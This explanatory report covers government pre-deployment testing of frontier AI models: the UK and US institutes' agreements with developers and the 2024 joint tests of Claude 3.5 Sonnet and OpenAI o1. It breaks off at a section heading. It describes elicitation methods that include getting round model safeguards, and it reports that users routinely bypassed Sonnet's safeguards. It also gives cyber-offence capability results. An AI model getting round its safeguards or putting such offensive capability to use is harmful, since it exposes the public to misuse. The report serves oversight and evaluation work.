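# Government access to frontier AI models before release, and how to code it in scenarios

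## What pre-deployment access is and why scenarios need a variable for it

Pre-deployment access is a government's ability to test an AI model before its developer releases it to the public or customers. Since 2023, the British and American governments have obtained it from leading AI companies, mostly through voluntary agreements. It lets officials find out whether a new model can, for example, help someone break into a computer network or make a pathogen, while there is still time to prepare or ask for changes.

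*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, defined frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. Which models qualify therefore changes with every round of releases. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted seven in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Laws need a fixed threshold, and legislators have mostly based it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. By June 2025, at least 30 models had crossed the European threshold, but only a handful had crossed the American ones.

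Compute indicates roughly how capable a model is overall, but it is a poor guide to whether the model can do a particular dangerous thing, so someone has to test for that. The British officials conceded in 2023 that nobody could reliably predict which new abilities a larger training run would bring. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that developers may not know a model's abilities even after building it.

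### From training to release

A developer builds a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model works through millions or billions of documents, predicting the next word and adjusting when it gets the word wrong. This phase uses most of the compute and produces most of the model's core abilities. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on smaller, carefully chosen data, to specialise it or to make it behave as the developer wants. The company's own staff may then use the model before the company releases it to selected customers or to the public. Updates follow, and some are large enough to change what the model can do.

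A government can test a model at any of these points. The memoranda that the US institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 provided for access both before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests a more ambitious schedule, with tests whenever a model overtakes the previous best, even in the middle of training, and again when the developer adds a tool such as web search or when outsiders discover a new way to draw out the model's abilities.

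The term "pre-deployment" is ambiguous because a company can use a model extensively in-house long before anyone outside has heard of it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to appear inside companies first, and some never to be released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how different the internal version can be from the public one. Staff often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let a model write to experimental code or launch training runs, which no outside customer's chatbot can do. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from the evaluation group METR, concludes that testing before release does nothing to catch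 a model misbehaving during training or internal use.

That conclusion holds for a test timed to the launch, but much less for one done before staff start using the model. The distinction matters a good deal in scenarios where companies keep their best models for internal use, because a government could test every model before its public release and still miss all of the best ones.

AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, fit the sequence even less well. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, agents blur the boundaries between development, testing and operation, and pre-deployment tests are a weak basis for predicting what an agent will do once it is running. The number of people who can use or misuse a model still jumps at release, so release remains the natural date to count back from.

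### The two institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, which kept the initials. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, focused the institute's work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and excluded bias and freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that the work would not change, but eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new focus a significant departure. Kyle's account was more accurate for the testing of new models, because the institute had already prioritised chemical, biological and cyber misuse under its old name.

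The American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and sat within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". Even so, he kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. He also told the centre to assess rival countries' AI systems and resist burdensome foreign rules on American technology.

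The latest name came with a change in official vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, as summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) referred to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Usage remains uneven. Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) found in December that some agencies still wrote "AI". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", but a news item below it still uses the name CAISI.

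### Why "strong government" is too coarse

In work on the future of AI, a scenario is a detailed account of how events could go. Planners use scenarios to test how a policy or institution would hold up under different conditions, without having to predict which conditions will occur. To build a set of scenarios, an author varies a few uncertain features of the world, such as how fast models improve or how many companies are near the frontier. Each feature is a variable, or an axis if the author treats it as a range between two extremes. A variable is worth including if changing it alone would change what happens next.

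A single scale from weak to strong government would describe real governments poorly, because each can fall at several points on it at once and the score would have to average them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts American car safety, where federal researchers crash vehicles, publish the data and set national standards, with the centre that tests AI. The centre has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The US government is therefore strong on car safety but has few staff for AI. Britain spends far more on its institute, but most of the companies on Sexton's list are American, so much of what its testers need is under US jurisdiction.

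A better approach is to split government strength into capacity variables, such as legal authority and staff. Each variable records how far a government can act in one respect. Pre-deployment access should be one of them because it determines when officials learn what a new model can do.

In two invented futures with identical laws, the government can order water companies to repair their software but cannot stop anyone releasing an AI model. In both, a developer plans to release a model on 1 June that can break into the control systems of waterworks. Officials in one future get the model on 1 May. Automated tests flag the danger within a week, and specialists confirm it by 22 May. The government then has ten days before release to get the waterworks patched, while the developer uses the results to tighten the model's safeguards. In the other future, officials read about the model on launch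 day. They run the same tests at the same speed and finish on 22 June, three weeks after the model became available to anyone with an account.

The pace in this story is realistic, though a little fast. The British institute's staff estimate that a light, automated round of testing takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. A standard round with some expert work also takes one to two weeks, and the deepest round takes several weeks. A month is enough for the first two if nothing goes wrong, but a few days before launch is too short for either.

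The example depends on its assumptions. The two futures would end the same way if there were no competent testers to use the month in the first one, if the developer found the danger in its own tests and warned the waterworks, or if ten days were too short to patch anything. Early access gives a government time, so its value depends on what the government can do with that time.

### Four features of access

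"Has access" is too broad a description, because it covers both testers who can type questions into a nearly finished model for three days and testers who receive an unrestricted version two months before release. Four features distinguish such cases.

- *Legal basis* is what the access rests on. It is voluntary if the developer may refuse without breaking a law, as under a memorandum of understanding (a signed statement of intent that courts normally will not enforce), and compelled if a legal power lets the government demand it, with a penalty for refusal.
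- *Depth* is what testers can see and do with the model, from sending it queries to examining its weights, the numbers that training has set.
- *Timing* is how long before release, and before use inside the company, testers get the model, and how long they keep it.
- *Revocability* is who can end or suspend the access, how fast, and at what cost to themselves.

Whether access is legally required, how deep it is, how early it comes and how long it lasts can all vary independently. A statute might require access that is shallow and late, while a cooperative company might volunteer deep access months before release and withdraw it the following year.

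### What access is not

People often confuse access with the reports that companies file. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier developers, both require such reports, including quarterly summaries of internal use. As Kwon and Casper read the laws in January 2026, regulators receive confidential summaries of risk without the underlying test data, and neither law provides a way to verify them independently. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that companies disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of the models they run internally. But even a better report covers only what its author chose to address, while a tester with access to the model can investigate other questions. Still, reporting isn't just a weaker form of access, because a quarterly summary can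 cover a model that a company uses internally and no government tester has examined.

Access also differs from the power to block a release. The American centre's published mandate covers agreements, evaluations and voluntary standards but gives it no authority to stop a launch, and the British institute's staff consider the science too immature for their tests to certify a model as safe. A government could also have the power to block a release without access to the model, and would then have to rely on what the company told it. Test findings can change a release even when nobody has the power to block it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They did so voluntarily, and another company with the same results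 might not have.

Testing skill is the easiest of these to overlook, but two teams with identical access can reach opposite findings. Much of the work is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do by rewording prompts, connecting it to tools, training it further or getting round its safeguards. The British institute writes and reviews its tests before a model arrives so that it doesn't spend a short testing window designing them. Its staff still admit that they are far from finding the most a determined attacker could get a model to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the year's developments that reliable testing before release has become harder. In a scenario, a government with early access but poor testers may therefore be worse off than one with no access, if its officials assume there was nothing to find because the testers found nothing.

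## The 2023 and 2024 agreements with the UK and US institutes

In June 2023, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a UK government taskforce, the forerunner of UK AISI, access to their models. Officials were still negotiating the extent of that access as they prepared for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, according to Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*.

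### What the participants agreed at Bletchley

On the second day of the summit, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to test new models together before release (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the "privileged access" Britain already had. A week later, a minister told Parliament that the government had secured "Government-led testing pre-deployment" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

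The document behind these announcements is much weaker. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement, an unsigned account by the host of what the participants accepted. (The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries had endorsed the day before, dealt with the risks of AI in general.) The statement lists ten countries, the European Union and the companies present: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. All of them "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They also "acknowledged" that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. Developers accepted a responsibility to test their own models, and governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders test them too. No company commits in the statement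 to handing a model to anyone.

The governments described their role as covering models "developed within their countries", a qualification that became important the following spring. Most frontier models were developed in the United States. A later sentence preserves governments' responsibility to protect their citizens wherever a model is deployed, so Britain still had a claim to test American models, though a less direct one.

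Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, gave MPs more detail on 8 November (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He said all nine companies had "signed up" to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. When Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, pressed him on whether the companies could still control access, Clifford replied that the agreement was non-binding: "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow."

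He also said Britain wanted testers to get each model in the form the public would get it. That meant a chatbot if the company planned to offer one, fine-tuning if customers could fine-tune, and the weights if the developer meant to publish them. The government had not asked for the weights of other models. Its arrangements with companies included "logging-free" access, so that what testers typed would not feed into later versions of the model. The government was still negotiating detailed contracts with the three companies that had promised access in June, and Clifford called them hugely complex because they involved commercial secrets, intellectual property and security.

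Britain therefore had a non-binding public statement and a set of unfinished private contracts that might place some obligations on three companies. When the argument over broken promises began a few months later, outsiders could read only the public statement.

### The dispute over British access in 2024

The first signs of trouble came in February 2024, three months after Bletchley, when the Financial Times reported that the companies still wanted to know how long testing would take and what would happen if the institute found faults, according to Gale (2024) in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, answered that companies had agreed governments should test models before release and that his staff were putting this into practice. His staff were already testing unreleased models such as Google's Gemini Ultra, according to Digital Watch's *Major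 tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. If it found faults, the government said, it would share findings "as appropriate" and expect developers to act on any risks before launch, as quoted in MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*.

In the spring, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the institute early access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models before deployment, and Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model on public sale, without giving the institute time to test it first. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to follow only American rules. People at other companies worried that testing would leak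 trade secrets or delay releases. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised the story in its newsletter.

Clifford had described the commercial side of this to MPs in November. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 after finishing it in the summer of 2022, when it had no serious chatbot competitor. By late 2023 it had several, and each month of testing delayed the product's release to customers. The Bletchley statement's wording about models developed in a government's own country gave Meta's objection some support, but Meta had also attended a session whose stated purpose was international collaboration on testing.

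Whether the companies broke a promise depends on which promise one means. The Center for AI Safety concluded that companies could not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests. Some of its readers objected that nobody could find a published text containing the commitment, and the newsletter's writers revised their opening paragraph to make the evidence clearer. One reader proposed that the companies had probably made a verbal agreement and violated its spirit without breaching anything in writing. This explanation fits the record best, since Clifford and Hogarth both described a promise to let governments test, and none of the companies that Politico quoted denied having made one. Accounts also differed on which companies had promised. Clifford counted nine, while *Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that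 studies AI and society, named only Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

The government did little to clear this up. On 17 April Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether the institute had received the models due for release and whether developers had made the changes it requested. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), she replied that the institute was testing models both before and after deployment, but that she could not name them because the information was "highly commercially sensitive". On changes, she repeated that the government expected "relevant action" where its testers found risks. In May, Computer Weekly reported, Clark's committee said it was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute could not get unreleased models, and asked the government to confirm which ones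 the institute had tested.

Secrecy about unreleased products is reasonable for a few weeks. The case for it is much weaker after launch, but the government has maintained it. In January 2026, after Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3, a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it early access to their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give a "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

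Access improved during 2024. Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June, and by November the institute listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced models. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, puts the total at 16 models. That total may include models already on sale, which the institute also tests, and the institute did not publish a breakdown. Its staff wrote elsewhere of "several" tests before deployment. An author coding British access for the spring of 2024 would record either nine companies, based on Clifford's evidence, or one, based on Politico's reporting, and there is no official count to settle the difference.

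### The UK–US memorandum of April 2024

While this dispute was developing, the two governments formalised their own cooperation. On 1 April 2024, Donelan and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding that took effect immediately. According to the UK government's published summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods and computing infrastructure, to collaborate on technical research and to explore staff exchanges. They also planned to carry out at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible" model.

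The arrangement was modest, since anyone can test a publicly accessible model. The memorandum gave neither institute a right of access to unreleased models, and it could hardly have done so, because those models belong to companies that were not parties to it. Information sharing was also subject to national laws and contracts, so if a developer's contract barred one institute from passing on results, the memorandum did not override it. The Center for AI Safety treated the partnership as an answer to Meta's complaint about foreign rules, but the partnership did not oblige Meta to give Britain anything.

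The arrangement let the two institutes share results once a company had agreed. Within three months, the British institute used it to share its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American institute, as described in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

### The American memoranda of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST presented them as the first of their kind between the US government and industry. Each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The agreements also covered joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks and on ways to reduce those risks. The institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British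 counterpart.

These few lines are the only public terms. NIST would not release the memoranda, and a spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. The private texts may well be more precise, but the announcement leaves much unspecified.

Neither "major" nor the procedure for deciding what counts as major has a public definition. Suppose a company retrains an existing model so that it becomes far better at finding security flaws, and sells it under the old name with a new date. A tester would want to see that model, but the company could reasonably describe it as an update.

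The announcement gives no notice period either, so a company could hand over a model two days before launch and still satisfy the phrase "prior to" release.

The public wording also doesn't specify how deep the access went. The British institute's experience suggests that this matters. In 2023 Clifford was content with the same form of access the public would have. After a year of testing, the AI Security Institute thought that was inadequate for a good evaluation. Its staff wanted a version of the model trained without safeguards alongside the one meant for release, the ability to switch off other protections, and access for fine-tuning. They also wanted regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators, and the company's internal test results for comparison. NIST's announcement mentions none of these, so the American testers might have had all of them or only a chat window.

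The announcement also includes no end date or terms for leaving. Either company could presumably have stopped cooperating without a legal penalty, but it is not known whether it would first have had to give notice, finish a test in progress or explain its decision.

The largest gap in the public terms is what happens after a bad test result. The US institute planned to give the companies feedback, but the terms do not commit them to act on it or to delay a launch while they do. The terms also do not specify whether the institute could warn other agencies or the public about a danger that a company wanted to keep quiet. Britain had at least said it expected developers to act before launch, though it could not enforce this. The US centre has since renegotiated both agreements.

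### Why the companies signed

Both companies gave reasons, and the most practical was expertise. In the spring, Politico had quoted Clark as sceptical about British testing, but he now welcomed the US institute's "wide expertise" and expected the work to strengthen Anthropic's ability to find and reduce risks. A company can hire biologists and hackers, but as Clifford had pointed out to MPs, it does not know what intelligence agencies know about the most serious cyber and biological threats, so it cannot judge very well whether its model's answers would help a real attacker. A government tester with the right clearances can, and the company gets the findings without paying for the tests.

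Reputation was a second reason. British ministers had complained since the summit that companies were marking their own homework, and testing by a government body was an obvious way to answer them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, hoped the collaboration would offer a framework "that the rest of the world can build on" and saw a role for the US institute in defining American leadership. A company that helps design the first arrangement has some influence over later ones, which may be stricter.

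The third reason was probably a California bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to certify that they had assessed and reduced catastrophic risks before releasing a model, and exposed them to lawsuits if they broke the rules. The state Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024, and the Senate approved it the next day, the same day NIST announced the memoranda. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all written to Californian lawmakers with objections. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the federal agreement, he added that it was important for such testing to happen "at a national level". Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, read the remark as a sly dig at the bill, and noted that companies would face penalties for breaking the state law but not for leaving a voluntary memorandum.

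The timing doesn't prove that the bill produced the agreements. Contracts of this kind take months to negotiate, and Anthropic had let the UK institute test a model in June. The bill also would not have given federal testers access to models, so the memoranda were not a direct substitute for it. But they strengthened its opponents' case, because opponents could now argue that a national body with expertise was already doing the testing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

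### The case for starting without a law

Donelan explained the government's reasoning to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December (*Oral evidence*, 2023). New models were due within six months, and passing a law in Britain takes about a year, so waiting for legislation would have meant missing a whole generation of models. Officials in Brussels had told her that the EU's new AI Office would need two or three years to become fully functional, whereas the British institute could begin at once. She also thought nobody yet understood the risks well enough to legislate properly, and that testing was the way to understand them.

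She was right about speed. Voluntary access produced tests of unreleased models in 2024, when no British statute could have. It also gave the institute practice, and some evidence suggests that the institute's competence brought in more companies. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported officials as saying that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading". *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the American think tank CEPA, also says the institute built trust among the companies by recruiting from Google DeepMind and other leading labs.

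It is less clear how much of this depended on the access being voluntary. The institute could hire good people because the government had given it £100 million for its first two years and allowed it to recruit from industry, and the government could have done both if the law had required access. The case for voluntary access is stronger for the informal side of testing, because a law can force a company to hand over a model, but it is harder to make the company's engineers explain over several weeks how they got the best performance out of it.

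The Ada Lovelace Institute made the opposing case in May 2024, shortly after the Politico story. It argued that voluntary agreements were already breaking down, since three of the four main developers had failed to provide the access Britain had requested. Where companies did cooperate, testers could usually only send prompts to the model, without seeing its training data. A company could also sell a different version from the one it showed testers, and small changes to a product can undo its safety features. The institute wanted Parliament to grant powers to compel access to models, training data and documentation, and to block unsafe releases, because it considered testing meaningless without the power to block.

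That last step goes too far, because test results can help a government prepare for a model it cannot stop, as in the waterworks example. The argument about dependence is much harder to answer. In the spring of 2024 the British government wanted models that several companies had not provided, and it had no legal power to demand them. It could only ask again, improve its testers and hope that companies would be embarrassed to refuse.

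Donelan had defended the voluntary approach as a matter of timing and accepted that every country would legislate eventually. By November 2024 the new Labour government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. In January 2025, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), it agreed with MPs that AI-specific legislation was required and promised to consult on binding rules shortly. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that in October 2025, nearly two years after Bletchley and almost twice as long as a law was supposed to take, Narayan told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models, still "in voluntary collaboration" with their developers.

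## The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1

US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. They published their findings on 19 November, within three months of US AISI signing the American memoranda. They then did the same with OpenAI's o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their findings on 18 December.

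Both tests went beyond the joint test of a public model that the two governments had planned in April. The choice of Sonnet is also a hint about what counts as a "major new model". Anthropic had released a Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and gave the October version the same name. It could have called the new version an update, but it still gave government testers access.

### How the institutes ran the tests

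US AISI and UK AISI described their procedure in a technical report on Sonnet. Staff first ran early versions of the tests on a development set, practice tasks that would not count towards the results. They read the output by hand, looking for faults that made the model seem weaker than it was, and then corrected the prompts and the software environments. They then ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results, fixed a few remaining bugs and wrote up their findings. Both institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

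The repairs mattered because a tester can easily mistake a fault in the test for a weakness in the model. In the British cyber tests, a change to the testing infrastructure made one of the model's tools time out. The model also sometimes found the right answer but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. Staff fixed the tool and counted the misformatted answers as correct.

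Many of the tests ran the model as an agent in a loop. The institutes' software sent the model a prompt containing the task, a list of available tools and a record of every step so far. The model replied with its reasoning and a proposed action. The software turned that action into a command, ran it on an isolated virtual computer, added the output to the record and sent the next prompt. A model looking for a flaw in a website might list the files in its first step, read the code of the login page in its second and try an attack in its third. If the attack failed, the error message would appear in the fourth prompt. The loop ended when the model solved the task or reached the step limit, which was 100 messages in the American cyber tests.

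Where a user could easily tell whether the model had succeeded, the institutes reported Pass@N, the fraction of tasks that the agent solved in at least one of N attempts. In its test, for example, o1 made ten attempts at each of four cryptography challenges. It solved Permuted ten times, Partial Tenacity three times, noisy-crc once and SLCG never. Its average success rate on a single attempt, Pass@1, is therefore (100% + 30% + 10% + 0%) ÷ 4 = 35%. Its Pass@10 is 3 ÷ 4 = 75%, because it solved three of the four at least once. Pass@10 is the better guide to what an attacker could do if they can easily retry and need only one success, while Pass@1 is more relevant when a failed attempt has serious consequences, such as setting off an alarm.

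The institutes reported most scores with a standard error, which estimates how much a score might have differed with other tasks of the same kind. For tasks that a model either solves or doesn't, the formula in the December report works out as √(p(1 − p) ÷ (n − 1)), where p is the fraction solved and n is the number of tasks. On the American cyber challenges, o1 solved 45% of 40 tasks, so the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39), or about 8 percentage points. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) pointed out in that report that the error bars leave out how much the results would change with a different agent design.

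The institutes ran many of the same tests on older models to judge what each release would add to the models already on sale. In November they used the June version of Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and in December they added the upgraded Sonnet. The November comparison was not entirely fair, because staff had tuned their agents mainly for the two versions of Sonnet. They accepted this because they were more worried about missing a dangerous jump in ability than about exaggerating a small one.

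| Test | Upgraded Sonnet (November) | Best comparison model | o1 (December) | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cyber challenges, Pass@10 | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| British cyber tasks, non-expert level, Pass@10 | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| British cyber tasks, apprentice level, Pass@10 | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| American machine-learning tasks, average score | 57% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
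| British software engineering tasks, success rate | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| British general reasoning tasks, success rate | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

### Biology

All the published biology results come from US AISI. It used five of the eight categories in LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The five covered DNA and protein sequences (600 questions), tables (244), figures (181), laboratory protocols (108) and molecular cloning (33), which means copying and recombining pieces of DNA. The benchmark's creators had collected answers from experts with PhD-level training, so the institute could compare the models with people.

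For the sequence and cloning questions, the institute gave the models a Python environment with standard biology software, since the human experts had also been able to use tools on these questions. The upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences with the tools, and much worse than them without. The tools had no clear effect on scores on the cloning questions. Sonnet roughly matched the experts on tables and was clearly weaker on cloning, protocols and figures.

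The sequence result is the most important of these because it shows how much testers can miss if they only ask a model questions. Anyone with a programming environment could have made the same improvement.

With the same kind of help, o1 came close to the experts on the sequence questions but didn't outperform them. On the cloning questions, it matched them when staff asked each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer. US AISI didn't use this method on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost.

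The December test also checked the effect of the multiple-choice format, which lets a model find the right answer by ruling out the wrong ones. Staff rewrote 200 sequence questions so that the model had to supply the answer itself, and o1 and most of the comparison models generally did worse. Some of o1's mistakes were tiny, such as giving the length of a DNA fragment as 380 when the answer was 379, which the automatic marking counted as wrong.

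None of this directly measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In November, US AISI deliberately tested practical research skills and left out knowledge of weapons. It recommended studies in which people carry out laboratory tasks with and without a model's help. In December, it was still unsure how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risks.

### Cyber

UK AISI used 47 tasks, 15 from a public competition and 32 private. In each, the model had to break into a system and find a "flag", usually a random string of characters. Private tasks are useful because a model may have seen the answers to public ones during training. Experts rated the tasks by the skill they required. The levels rose from "technical non-expert" (such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security) to "apprentice" (one to three years of professional experience), "practitioner"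 and "expert". Most tasks were at the two lowest levels, and none were at the level of a state's hackers.

In November the upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 non-expert tasks, compared with 82% for the June version and 52% for GPT-4o. At apprentice level the figures were 36%, 29% and zero. There were only 14 apprentice tasks, so the upgraded model solved five and the June version four.

To find out why Sonnet failed, British staff also gave it hints or stepped in when it got stuck. On one apprentice task it sometimes suggested the right weakness to attack, but it couldn't write a working attack even after staff gave it the correct strategy and an outline of the code. On a harder task it consistently found two of three weaknesses but couldn't exploit the one that mattered most. These observations are more useful than the percentages for judging what a competent criminal, who would supply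 the missing steps, might have done with the model.

US AISI used Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of them at least once in ten attempts, and the best comparison model solved 14. In the December test, o1 solved 18, including three in cryptography that no comparison model solved, and the best comparison models solved 14. o1's lead of ten percentage points is more convincing than the standard errors of about 8 points on each score suggest, because all the models attempted the same challenges and o1 solved every one that any comparison model did. The lead was still narrow, since o1 solved one of its three extra challenges only once in ten attempts.

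Competition records also allow a comparison with humans, because they show how long the first team took to solve each challenge. Across both tests, no model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first team more than 75 minutes. The hardest had taken almost 25 hours. The limit of 100 messages may have held o1 back slightly, because it was still solving new challenges late in its runs, when the other models had mostly stopped.

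The American results made o1 look like the stronger hacker, but in the British tests it did slightly worse than the upgraded Sonnet, which was already on sale. It solved 79% of the non-expert tasks, against Sonnet's 90%, and 36% of the apprentice tasks, against 46%. (The cyber chapter's summary gives o1 46% at apprentice level, but the detailed results and the institutes' web summary both give 36%.) An official's ranking of the two models would therefore have depended on which results they read. Most of the British differences were within the margin of error, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that o1 was unusually good at cryptography puzzles and otherwise about as capable as its rivals.

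### Software and AI development

The institutes tested these skills partly because a model that is harmless by itself might help someone build a harmful one. US AISI used MLAgentBench, in which an agent has to improve a machine-learning system, such as one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. The score is 0% if the agent does no better than the starting version and 100% if it matches the best human result. If the starting version were right 50% of the time and the best human result were 90%, an agent that raised this to 70% would score 50%.

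In November, the upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% (standard error 7 points), the June version 46% (standard error 5), and GPT-4o 23% (standard error 6). The report's summary gives 48% for the June version. US AISI did not consider the upgraded Sonnet's lead over the June version statistically significant. In December, o1 averaged 48%, about the same as the upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview, which each averaged 49%.

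The second test also shows how easily such scores change. The upgraded Sonnet fell from 57% in November to 49% in December, and the June version fell from 46% to 30%, though neither model had changed. The institute had changed the test, raising the number of attempts from five to ten and the message limit from 60 to 100. It also left one of November's nine tasks out of the December average, but this doesn't explain the upgraded Sonnet's drop, because leaving that task out in November would have raised its score slightly. The June version's drop of 16 points is larger than the gap between any two of the three leading models in December.

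UK AISI used its own collection of tasks, over half of them adapted from METR's. The tasks took human experts between five minutes and 20 hours. In software engineering, the upgraded Sonnet scored 66%, barely above the June version's 64%, but on general reasoning it scored 47%, ahead of GPT-4o's 35% and the June version's 29%. It succeeded 5% of the time in longer machine-learning tasks, and the other two models never succeeded. o1 scored 57% on general reasoning, close to o1-preview's 58%, but only 50% in software engineering, against 67% for the upgraded Sonnet.

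Both institutes also tested the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards and found that users could routinely get round them, as earlier research had found with other AI systems.

Later models far exceed these scores. In 2024 almost every attempt at the British practitioner and expert tasks failed. In 2025 UK AISI tested the first model that could complete cyber tasks meant for experts with more than ten years of experience. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version of Mythos later completed all of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. *AI agents put offensive cyber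 within reach of novices*, from the think tank RAND, suggests that flag-finding tests may be approaching saturation, the point at which the best models solve nearly everything and the scores no longer distinguish them.

### What "joint" meant in practice

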